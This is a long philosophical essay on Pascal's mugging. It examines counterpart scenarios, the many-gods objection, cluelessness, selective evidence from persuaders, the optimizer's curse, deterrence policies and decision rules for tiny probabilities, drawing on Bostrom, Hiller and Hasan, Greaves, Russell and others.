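Bostrom's Pascal put the probability of getting the reward if he pays, p, at one in 10 quadrillion. He never considered q, the probability of getting it if he doesn't pay, which amounts to setting q at zero. If q is also one in 10 quadrillion, paying gains him nothing and costs him his wallet. He would have no reason to pay even if he were certain of getting 10^18 happy days either way.

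### The stranger in the alley

Hiller and Hasan end their dialogue by questioning this zero through a stranger's "many muggers" argument. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, the stranger asks how he knows that the mugger's companions are on the mugger's side. One of them might later give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined to pay. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal reminds him that they were supposed to be reluctant to give zero probability to anything metaphysically possible.

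1. Pascal's choice depends on what might happen if he refuses as well as on what might happen if he pays.
2. By describing his offer, the mugger has brought into Pascal's calculation a remote chance of a vast reward for paying.
3. There are also remote chances of vast rewards for refusing. Pascal has left them out because nobody mentioned them.
4. Pascal can match each remote outcome of paying with a remote outcome of refusing that has the same probability and the same value.
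5. Once both are in the calculation they cancel, and only the wallet is left. Pascal should keep it.

The mugger can hardly dispute the first three claims, since he relies on the principle that whatever is possible has some probability. The claim that the remote outcomes match is harder to defend. Pascal first suggests that all scenarios that break the laws of nature are about equally improbable. The mugger replies that some of these scenarios combine others, and must be less probable than the ones they combine. For example, an Operator who grants bliss and also turns the Seine into wine is less probable than an Operator who grants bliss.

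The stranger therefore proposes matching the outcomes in pairs. If Pascal gives up his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might grow wings and land in his own sink, which is just as likely for all anyone can tell. The mugger objects that his sink is probably bigger. The stranger grants that some of these possibilities may be more likely than others, but says Pascal has no reason to expect more from the remote outcomes of paying, taken together, than from those of refusing. The stranger concedes that if they did not balance, maybe Pascal should take the offer.

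### What Pascal notices and what he counts

Hiller and Hasan distinguish two kinds of salience. A possibility has decision-theoretic salience once it enters the calculation, and psychological salience when a person has it in mind. When Pascal gave the mugger a formula for the probability of x days, he took account of a promise of 4,017 days without thinking of that number. Conversely, a person can watch a film about dragons and make no allowance for them when she plans a holiday.

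But people usually calculate with the possibilities they have noticed. The mugger takes advantage of this by drawing Pascal's attention to remote rewards for paying, while the matching rewards for refusing go unnoticed. Pascal can therefore go wrong even if his credence in the mugger's story is reasonable and imagining the story has not raised it, because he includes remote possibilities when he evaluates paying but leaves them out when he evaluates refusing.

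### Small risks that do not cancel

The mugger accuses Pascal of ignoring small probabilities. Pascal replies that he takes many of them seriously. If he goes for a drive, his car's emissions may do a little harm to the climate. They may also do a little good, but harm is more likely, so the two possibilities do not cancel out, and he has a reason to avoid frivolous drives.

The mugger then points out that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility is extremely improbable, but if Pascal may ignore each one for that reason, he seems entitled to ignore the whole risk.

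Suppose the mugger has a 10 percent chance of knocking Pascal out if Pascal stays close, and a 1 percent chance if he steps back. If we spread each chance evenly over a quadrillion instants, the risk at each instant is one in 10 quadrillion if he stays and one in 100 quadrillion if he steps back. The higher figure is the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's story. Pascal should still step back, because staying makes the risk at every instant ten times greater and nothing offsets the extra risk. He can disregard the mugger's promise because a counterpart scenario offsets it, not because it is improbable.

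For the same reason, Hiller and Hasan do not claim to have answered every argument from tiny probabilities. They say their reply to Balfour's mugger, who appealed to the long-term future of humanity, works only for risks that have counterparts, though they think at least some of the mugger's risks do.

They also extend the idea to the St. Petersburg game. After fifty heads in a row, their Pascal would be less excited about his winnings than worried that he had gone mad or was living in a faulty simulation. He wonders whether, past some point, the result of the coin flip would stop affecting his chance of getting the reward. If that point came after fifty flips, the later prizes would give him no reason to play, and the game would be worth only about $50 to him.

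### Many gods

The many-muggers argument adapts an old objection to Pascal's wager, that it treats the Catholic God as the only God who might exist. In 1746, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes later versions of the objection. J. L. Mackie observed that the church that offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. In 1966, James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more gods, since for every real number x one can imagine a God who likes contemplating x more than doing anything else.

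Several critics of the wager, most emphatically Ian Hacking in 1972, have granted that its conclusion follows from its premises, so the many-gods objection attacks a premise, the list of possibilities. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, says that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection succeeds.

Other critics deny even that the conclusion follows. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has a 50% chance of getting an infinite expectation, and half of infinity is still infinity. Someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger may also end up believing, so that choice has infinite expected utility too. Pascal can't use this argument against the mugger, because the mugger's reward is finite. If tossing a coin to decide whether to pay halves Pascal's chance of the reward, its expected value falls from 100 days to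 50.

Defenders of the wager have tried to show that some gods are better bets than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, one should choose the option most likely to bring the reward. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that have "no backing of tradition". Schlesinger and William Lycan argued that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals and therefore more probable.

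James Franklin instead argued that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of 1660, who gave credence only to Catholicism and atheism. Paul Saka replied that these Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined other religions. Franklin and Saka disagree partly about salience, or which gods those Parisians had reason to include in their calculations.

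Schlesinger's rule is plausible because probabilities still seem to matter when the stakes are infinite. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares two options. The first has a 9 percent chance of an infinitely bad outcome and a 1 percent chance of an infinitely good one. The second reverses these chances, and both have a 90 percent chance of the same ordinary outcome. Neither has a defined expected utility, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. But the second option is plainly preferable. It offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some, which the paper takes as a sufficient reason to choose it. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses infinite utilities of different sizes, which allow it to state the many-gods objection precisely.

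If probabilities break ties, the objection works only if the gods are equally probable. *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)* defends the objection on the grounds that atheists and agnostics typically have no more reason to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives, "or at any rate, hardly any more". But under Schlesinger's rule, even slightly more reason would be enough to decide in favor of the Christian God.

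### How close the match must be

Yudkowsky had considered a many-gods reply to the mugging in his 2007 post. He thought it easily answered Pascal's original wager, since there is "an Allah for every Christ and a Zeus for every Allah", as well as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. When all the rewards are infinite, one can argue that they cancel. But the mugger's rewards are finite, and an AI that did the calculation would compare their probabilities. Unless these cancelled exactly, the AI's choice would depend on the tiny differences that remained.

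Suppose Pascal's credence that he will get the happy days is one in 10 quadrillion if he refuses, and one part in a billion higher if he pays. The difference is 10^-25. At the original promise of 10^18 days, this difference is worth less than a hundredth of a second of happiness. The table shows what paying gains him, after subtracting one day for the wallet, as the number of days at stake grows and his credences stay the same.

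| Days at stake | Exact match | Reward likelier if he pays, by one part in a billion | Reward likelier if he refuses, by one part in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | −1 | about −1 | about −1 |
| 10^25 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 10^27 | −1 | 99 | −101 |
| 10^30 | −1 | 99,999 | −100,001 |

If the mugger promises more than 10^25 days, ten million times his original offer, Pascal should pay. Pascal can keep his wallet only if the relative difference between the two credences is smaller than c / (p × N). This limit is 1 percent for a promise of 10^18 days and one part in 100 billion for a promise of 10^27. For 3^^^3 days, no one could make a precise enough estimate.

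The last column also creates a problem for Hiller and Hasan, even though Pascal keeps his wallet. With 10^27 days at stake, he should refuse even if the mugger offered to give him ten wallets. Remote scenarios would still determine his decision. Ordinary considerations such as the value of money matter only if the remote scenarios on each side cancel out.

Exact cancellation also raises a technical problem when the mugger brings in his Boss and her helpers. Pascal's expected return is then infinite if he pays, and matching scenarios make it infinite if he refuses. Hiller and Hasan pair the two infinite series term by term, so that the difference within each pair is zero. This is a sensible way to compare the options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes proposals to compare options by the expected difference between their payoffs. But this method refines classical decision theory, which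 Hiller and Hasan say they leave intact.

### Whether ignorance makes the chances equal

Small differences between scenarios need not average out, even when there are many scenarios on each side. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains why the actual consequences of an action do not. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of them later conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. The good and bad effects partly cancel, but their total behaves like a walk in which each step is equally likely to go left or right. After a million steps, the walker is on average about 800 steps from where he started, and the distance tends to grow as he continues.

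Greaves thinks the helper can still ignore these effects when deciding what to do. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might refraining, through an equally plausible chain of events. If the helper gives the two stories equal credence, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and refraining. One action will probably turn out much better than the other, but she has no more reason to expect this of helping than of refraining.

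This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal credence to rival possibilities when their evidence favors none of them. James Lenman objected that the principle is false. In its general form it does give contradictory answers, because the credences depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Pascal met this problem with the robbers. Counting armed and unarmed ones separately cut the Operator's share of the credence from a third to a quarter.

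Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People rightly give equal credence to heads and tails when they know nothing about a coin, and analyses of medical trials often start with priors that favor no particular result. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when indifference is justified, but thinks it clearly is when each story has a precise counterpart.

An offer that Pascal merely imagines has an equally plausible opposite. He can imagine that the next person he meets will secretly reward him for handing over his wallet, or just as easily for keeping it. The stories differ only in which action earns the reward, and nothing he knows favors either. So inventing a mugger gives him no reason to part with his wallet, even if he has to give the invented story some credence.

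Yudkowsky's AI might not be able to reason this way. Its priors depend on the lengths of programs. If the program for "reward him if he refuses" is one bit longer than the program for "reward him if he pays", the AI must think the first scenario half as probable as the second, so the two credences are far from equal. A person could dismiss the extra bit as an accident of the programming language, but the AI would need a reason to choose a language in which the two programs have the same length.

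### When there are reasons on both sides

A real mugger asserts only one of the stories, so they are no longer exact counterparts. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if a choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect is "extremely unlikely either way". If the mugger's word is any evidence for his story, the happy days he promises are foreseeable in this sense, and Pascal can't appeal to indifference.

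Commenters on Yudkowsky's post had a similar dispute about the threat to kill people. One pointed out that the mugger might kill them even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them even if he doesn't, so the possibilities seem to cancel out. Another noted that there is no obvious reason to torture people only if one *is* paid. Someone might hurt people to enforce a demand for money, but it is much harder to see why he would hurt them because the demand had been met.

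But Pascal can also think of reasons to refuse. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need his wallet, and might be testing whether he can resist an obvious swindle. Greaves calls this kind of situation complex cluelessness. A person has some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

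Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, through the children they later have and through changes in birth rates, and these effects may matter more than the deaths prevented. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Someone who finds them inconclusive need not give each conclusion a credence of one half, because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical.

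*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails. If so, people are clueless even where she thinks they can rely on indifference, and Pascal might not be able to dismiss even the offers he makes up.

Greaves suggests that a clueless person may need a range of credences. Suppose Pascal's range allows the happy days to be up to one part in a billion more likely if he pays, or up to that much more likely if he refuses. With 10^27 days at stake, his expected gain from paying lies anywhere between −101 and 99 days. Greaves considers three rules for such cases, none of which requires Pascal to pay. The most liberal permits both paying and refusing, the strictest permits neither, and under the third it is indeterminate whether either is permissible.

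She thinks the third rule comes closest to explaining why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she notes that decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or even whether to give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people manage to make them. If Pascal treats the mugger's offer as another such decision, he can reasonably keep his wallet, though he cannot say that refusing has the higher expected value.

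### A little real evidence

The effect of further evidence depends on which possibility it supports. Suppose Pascal starts with a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that he will be rewarded for handing over his wallet, and the same credence that he will be rewarded for refusing. The mugger then correctly guesses how many coins are in the wallet. This might raise Pascal's credence that the mugger has strange powers, but a being with strange powers might reward him for refusing. If the guess supports both possibilities equally, the two credences rise together and the difference between them remains zero.

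If the two stories were not equally probable to begin with, evidence of powers makes the difference larger. Suppose the reward was one part in a billion more likely if Pascal paid, and a more impressive display makes both stories a billion times as probable. His credence that paying will bring the reward is now about one in 10 million, and the difference has grown from 10^-25 to 10^-16. For a promise of 10^18 days, the difference was worth a fraction of a second before the display, which Pascal could safely ignore, but it is now worth 100 days, so he should pay.

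Even if Pascal starts out thinking the reward is exactly as probable whether he pays or refuses, evidence that connects payment with the reward can change that. Suppose he learns that a neighbor gave the mugger his wallet last week and has been unusually cheerful ever since. The neighbor's mood has many likelier explanations, but Pascal concludes that the reward for paying is 10 percent more probable than he had thought, and his estimate for refusing stays the same. The two probabilities now differ by 10^-17, so if the mugger promises 10^18 days, paying gains Pascal an expected ten days in exchange for a wallet worth one. He should pay, although he is still practically certain that the mugger is lying.

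## When someone else chooses which hypotheses you hear

If Pascal heard about his cheerful neighbor from the mugger, he should ask about the neighbors the mugger did not mention. The mugger decides which stories Pascal hears and which facts come with them. In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger also decides when Pascal has to state his credence. These choices help the mugger whether or not his story is true.

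### Who has to name a number first

The mugger can always promise enough days to outweigh Pascal's credence if Pascal states it first. But if the mugger has to name the number of days first, Pascal can judge how credible that promise is before he decides.

The Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue tries hard to avoid quoting odds before the mugger names a reward. He objects that the mugger might promise something impossible, such as a round square chocolate cake, and the mugger agrees to rule that out. The mugger then says he would accept a range of odds. Pascal offers one from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero", which gives the mugger no number to multiply, so the mugger asks for a proper lower bound. Pascal responds by asking for the largest reward the mugger can deliver. The mugger says there is no largest reward, although any reward he gives will be finite. Pascal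 then declines to quote any odds until he hears a specific offer.

The mugger fairly points out that Pascal could state a credence now and lower it later, because the promise will give him new information. But Pascal learns very little about the mugger's powers from the promise in Bostrom's dialogue, because the mugger just promised 100 times as many days as Pascal's stated odds required. If Pascal had put the odds at one in a million, the mugger would have promised 100 million days.

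Pascal can keep the mugger from fitting the offer to his credence by not revealing it. Withholding a number like this helps a lot in ordinary bargaining, where a buyer who reveals the most he would pay will probably end up paying it. But a mugger who never means to deliver loses nothing by promising too much, whereas a seller who asks for too much may lose the sale. The mugger in Yudkowsky's 2007 post opens with 3^^^^3 lives without asking for a credence, because that number is enough to outweigh almost any credence his victim might be keeping to himself.

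Keeping his credence secret also doesn't settle what it should be. It is supposed to be his honest opinion, so he can't lower it just to win. When the mugger objects that withholding it is ad hoc, Pascal could answer that he refuses whenever the person asking will use the answer to set the terms. That is a good reason to keep quiet, but he still has to do the same calculation in his head.

### Evidence that the speaker has picked

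Suppose the mugger says he has made this kind of deal, for ordinary sums of money, with ten other people. He names three who got what he promised, and all three confirm it. For simplicity, suppose Pascal thinks the mugger is either reliable and keeps three promises in four, or unreliable and keeps half, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. How much the three confirmations should change Pascal's credences depends on how the mugger chose which people to name.

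| How the mugger chose whom to name | Chance of this evidence if he is reliable | Chance if he is unreliable | Pascal's new credence that he is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| His first three customers, whatever happened to them | 0.42 | 0.125 | 77% |
| Any three customers who got their money | 0.9996 | 0.945 | 51% |
| Every customer who got his money | 0.003 | 0.117 | 3% |

If the mugger searched his list for three satisfied customers to name, he has shown almost nothing, because even an unreliable man would have at least three out of ten about 95 percent of the time. If he would have named every satisfied customer, the other seven must have lost their money. Pascal therefore has to update both on the three people getting their money and on the mugger naming them.

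Economists have studied the third kind of speaker at length, beginning with work such as Paul Milgrom's in 1981. They model a seller who can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Buyers know this and assume that whatever he leaves out is bad. A seller with fairly good news then has to reveal it, or buyers will take him for a seller with worse news. In the simplest models, sellers end up revealing nearly everything. Pascal can't rely on this inference, because he doesn't know how many customers there were and can't verify most of what the mugger tells him.

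Selection matters for hypotheses too. Some being might reward Pascal for paying, or for refusing. A man who wants the wallet will mention only the first possibility, whichever is true. If all muggers did this, what they said would be no evidence for either possibility. But suppose one in 100 is candid and would have told Pascal to keep his wallet if refusing brought the reward. The mugger's speech is then certain if paying brings the reward and 99 percent likely if refusing does, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.01. Yet for a promise of 10^18 days, even this small difference is about enough to justify paying. Accounting for selection makes the mugger's evidence much weaker, but a larger promise can make up for that.

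### Explanations for facts already known

Some persuaders supply no new facts and only tell people how to interpret the ones they have. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes listeners who can judge explanations but can't invent them. They adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts most probable, given what they already believed.

Their 2019 working paper gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor assumes that each start-up had the same chance of success, but has no idea what that chance was. From the record, she should give the sixth start-up a 57 percent chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur tells her that his chance of success changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count, which raises the estimate to 80 percent. His explanation also fits the record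 better, because the five results have a probability of 8.3 percent under his explanation and 1.7 percent under hers. She adopts his explanation, even though hers is true in this example.

The likelihood ratio of five overstates the evidence for a change, because the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after he knew the results. The change could have come in any of the four gaps between start-ups. If the investor treats these as equally likely, the results have an average probability of 3.8 percent, and the ratio in favor of some change falls to about 2.3. If her prior probability of a change was one in ten, she should now raise it to about one in five and give the sixth start-up a 61 percent chance of success.

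In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, listeners make both mistakes. They have no priors over explanations and do not allow for the persuader's freedom to choose one after the fact. They also do not discount what biased speakers say, though the results are broadly similar if they hold such speakers to a stricter standard. These are assumptions, and the model does not measure how often they hold for real people. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend them by pointing out that even experimental economists only recently began to register their hypotheses in advance.

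Persuaders also face limits in this model. An explanation that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give a listener little reason to change her mind. No one can persuade a basketball fan that a single successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. For the same reason, the mugger will struggle to persuade Pascal that asking for money in an alley is a sign of magic powers. He can raise Pascal's credence only so far, but he can still promise as large a reward as he likes.

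In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who offer interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. Suppose a merchant gives a voyage an even chance of success, and a fortune-teller offers him two theories. On the first, a calm night comes before every successful voyage and half of the failed ones. On the second, a windy night does. The first theory fits better if the night is calm, and the second fits better if it is windy. If the merchant adopts whichever theory fits better, his credence in success will rise from 50 to 67 percent whatever the weather. He could have predicted this rise before seeing the weather, so the weather cannot have been evidence for success. If he had started with equal credence in the two theories and kept both in mind, he would have stayed at 50 percent.

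### The highest estimate is probably too high

Even without a persuader, Pascal can mislead himself by comparing many options and choosing the one that looks best. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their illustration, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Her errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of her three estimates will still be 0.85 on average, so she expects to gain that much from an option worth nothing. The overestimate grows with the number of options, reaching about 2 when there are 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

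The curse weakens when one option really is better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler 2007) corrects a simulation error that had made the problem look smaller. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, people choose the best option 73 percent of the time and still overestimate their choice by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

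If all the estimates are equally reliable, the best-looking option is still the best choice, though on average it will be worth less than estimated. When reliability varies, the curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this point. Suppose Pascal can buy a loaf that he knows is worth 1, or invest in one of ten schemes. All ten schemes are worthless, but his estimates of their value have a standard error of 3. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one will look better than the loaf, and on average the best-looking one will seem to be worth 4.6.

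In Pascal's mugging, the mugger searches for a story that will persuade his victim. Bostrom's mugger tried several offers of money before he turned to happiness and magic, and he stopped when Pascal agreed. A mugger who keeps trying stories until one works is likely to end with a story whose probability his victim has overestimated.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate toward a prior, as Karnofsky's adjustment does. Another is to get a second estimate of the top-ranked option. This works if the second estimate has no bias of its own, but people often get it from a source with the same faults as the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 *Management Science* papers that used data to find better decisions and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with the same kind of statistical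 model used to choose the decisions, and 35 with the very same model.

Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that matches refugees to cities, in which no matching could produce more employment than a random one. The usual method still reported gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates of the gains from real programs range from 22 to 75 percent, though the simulation does not prove that those estimates are false. Fitting a second model to separate data does not reliably fix the problem, because both models may err in the same direction. If the original assignments were random, a sounder check is to look at the outcomes of people who happened to get the assignment the model recommends. Pascal could do something similar by finding people who had already paid the mugger, without letting the mugger choose them.

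### Planning for mistakes about tiny probabilities

In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal may be overestimating the value of the mugger's offer. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld that he has lost his wallet, and Arnauld warns him that a gang preys on people who reason as he does. Pascal is delighted, since each new mugger will bring him another large expected gain. He sees no point in planning to refuse, because if he updates correctly and will judge an offer worth taking once he has heard it, the best plan now is to take it.

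Arnauld asks how sure Pascal is that he will update correctly. The difference between a credence of 10^-16 and one of 10^-19 can turn a good offer into a bad one, and nobody can reliably tell which is right by looking at a man in a dark alley. In a simple case, half the muggers have a probability of 10^-16 of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a probability of 10^-20. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is no better than a coin toss. Whichever estimate he makes, the true probability averages about 5 × 10^-17, halfway between the two.

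Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough to give him an apparent return of 50 percent. If Pascal estimates 10^-16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. Pascal will value this at 1.5 days, but at the average probability it is worth only 0.75 days, less than his wallet, so he should plan to refuse. If he estimates 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days for the same apparent return. At the average probability this is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept.

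Pascal therefore plans to turn down the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. He calls this bizarre himself, but it follows because the mugger sets the promise after hearing Pascal's estimate. A lower estimate brings a larger promise, even though the estimate was only a guess. Allowing for mistakes also gives Pascal little protection here. It halves the value of the offer when his estimate is high, so a mugger who offers a hundredfold return instead of 50 percent still gets the wallet.

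Pascal objects that if he knows his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees, but thinks that real estimates are not completely worthless. He proposes a second model, in which Pascal's errors follow a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude. Strictly, the scale is the logarithm of the odds, but for tiny probabilities this is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability. The true probability centers on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's error has a standard deviation of three. According to the dialogue, Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, and so refuse a mugger who offers a hundredfold return.

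That figure does not follow from the model. To combine the prior with the estimate, Pascal weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives

center = (9 × (−16) + 4 × (−12)) / 13 = −14.77

variance = 36 / 13 = 2.77

The true probability is therefore most likely near 10^-14.8, far below his estimate. But expected utility depends on the average probability, and when the possible probabilities span several orders of magnitude, the few highest largely determine the average. For a bell curve over exponents, the exponent of the average is the center plus 1.15 times the variance, which here is −11.58, a probability of about 2.6 × 10^-12. So Pascal should multiply his estimate by 2.6 instead of dividing it by 225. Using 13/36 for the variance instead of 36/13 gives the published figures.

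| Pascal's estimate | Correction in the dialogue | Correction that follows from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | divide by about 5,000 | divide by about 9 |
| 10^-12 | divide by 225 | multiply by about 2.6 |
| 10^-20 | multiply by about 1,500 | multiply by about 900,000 |

On the corrected figures, Pascal should refuse an offer of a hundredfold return only if his estimate is above about 10^-8.5, as it would be for roughly one mugger in 50. With about nine muggers in ten, he should plan to be more willing to pay than his estimate suggests. Even if he also tended to guess a thousand times too high, he would have to divide an estimate of 10^-12 by only about three.

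Arnauld applies the model to twenty-first-century charitable donors, who may have to choose between nets that prevent fevers and speculative "magical machines" that could benefit far more people. He thinks they should expect to overestimate very small probabilities and scale down their expected utilities accordingly. He is right that such errors make the average estimate too high. But a donor has a particular estimate in front of her, and a small chance that the truth is much higher can outweigh a large chance that it is lower. Both characters accept that whether she should scale down depends on her prior and on the mistakes she tends to make. They also agree that allowing for errors never removes the basic problem, because some promise is always large enough to outweigh the adjustment.

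### Whether to be someone who pays

Russell's Pascal plans as though his decision won't affect how muggers behave, but it might if they can find out his policy. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* argues that someone who would hand over five dollars should by the same reasoning hand over his house, or agree to a lifetime of obedience, since the mugger only has to change the numbers. The mugger wouldn't need to make a clear threat. If four garbled letters arrive, there is one chance in 456,976 that they originally read PMUG, for "Pascal's mugging", and an astronomical stake divided by 456,976 is still astronomical. Refusing, however, should discourage muggers who want the money.

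Another commenter answered that losses of this kind are far too small to matter beside 3^^^^3 lives. Suppose that paying once would attract so many frauds that Pascal eventually lost everything he will ever own. That is the most he can lose, and he values it at 10,000 happy days. The risk is a good reason to refuse Bostrom's offer, which has an expected gain of 99 days. But there is no limit to what the mugger can promise, and at the same credence a promise of 10^21 days has an expected value of 100,000 days, which outweighs the loss.

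Some costs of paying do grow with the stakes. Someone who pays every mugger may have no money left when one turns up who is more credible or promises more. But this only gives Pascal a reason to wait for a better offer, not to refuse every offer he will ever get.

The deterrence argument also holds at high stakes, because deterrence changes the probability of the threatened harm itself. Suppose that out of every 10^20 people known to pay, ten receive a threat from a being with real powers, and in two cases the being carries it out despite the payment. Out of every 10^20 people known to refuse, only one receives such a threat, because threatening them gains little, and the being carries it out. Refusing then halves the risk, whether the threat is against a thousand people or 3^^^^3. But if three refusers received threats instead of one, and all three threats were carried out, the risk from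 refusing would be 1.5 times the risk from paying. Nobody has any idea what the real figures are. The argument also applies only to threats. Bostrom's mugger makes an offer, and if Pascal refused all offers, he would deter genuine benefactors as well as frauds.

Deterrence works only if the person making the threat knows or can predict the victim's policy. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) surveys cases in which someone can predict another's policy and the best choice in the moment may differ from the best policy to have committed to. In XOR blackmail, an honest and all-knowing blackmailer tells a woman that either she will send him $100 or she has a hidden illness, but not both. Paying would be evidence that she is healthy, but it would not make her healthy. If her policy is to pay, he can truthfully send this message only when she is well, and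 she loses $100. If her policy is to refuse, he can send it only when she is ill, and she keeps her money. Casper concludes that she should refuse.

In another of Casper's cases, the best policy is to pay. An honest predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks a man for a dollar. If it lands heads, the predictor gives him $10, but only if it predicts that he would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, he has nothing to gain by paying, yet a man with a policy of paying gains an average of $4.50 per toss. An Operator who secretly rewards people for being willing to pay muggers would give Pascal a similar reason to pay. So Pascal can't settle the matter by choosing a policy instead of an act. He still has to decide which beings he is likely to meet, and unlike the people in Casper's examples, he has no reason to think they are honest.

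The commenter who recommended defying muggers made an exception for unique threats. He thought it reasonable to give five dollars toward a system for deflecting a meteor, because paying to stop one meteor doesn't make another more likely. He would probably also pay a mugger who, unlike all the previous ones, appeared out of thin air.

### Arguments one cannot check

Regardless of how muggers respond, Pascal might refuse because he is bad at judging arguments like this one. The blogger Scott Alexander defends such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's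 Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he could not judge arguments in this field and now accepts what the professors say. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior.

That is correct, and it is enough to protect him from Velikovsky, but it does not protect Pascal from the mugger, who never needed to raise Pascal's credence. To keep his wallet, Pascal has to refuse to act on an argument he cannot check, even when his own calculation favors it. Alexander thinks everyone does this in practice. He has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

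Anyone who follows this policy will sometimes ignore a true warning. Suppose one in 1,000 of the alarming arguments that Pascal can't refute is true, and acting on any of them takes him a day. He does better to ignore them all unless heeding the true one would save him more than 1,000 days. If he puts no limit on how much could be at stake, he can't justify the policy by its expected utility. Alexander recognizes this drawback, and is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments this way. He writes that they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

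Deferring to experts does not always protect people from the worst arguments. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics wrote in a comment on the essay that nearly everyone involved, up to the US Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. A citizen who trusted the most distinguished opinion of the time would have wrongly supported sterilization, and could have avoided the mistake by refusing to be argued into it.

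Pascal might do better to ask whether anybody could check the claim. Alexander describes how doctors ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them. Some patients miss out on an effective treatment in the meantime, but a true result can eventually be accepted. Astronomers can look for a meteor and will find it if it is there, but they have no way to check the mugger's claim about the Seventh Dimension. By waiting for a check, Pascal would keep his wallet and still have a good chance of helping to stop the meteor. He would do worst when a true warning leaves no time for checking, and a mugger has a strong incentive to claim that kind of urgency.

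## Decision rules that limit the exposure

Pascal can keep his credence of one in 10 quadrillion and still refuse the mugger at once, without waiting for anyone to check the claim, if he adopts a decision rule that limits how much such a small credence can affect his choice. The rule could cap the value of happy days or ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas examine both ideas, starting from a story in which nobody lies and everyone knows the odds.

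### Fifty thousand trades

God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works only with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Every further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour she has made 50,000 trades.

| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
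|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

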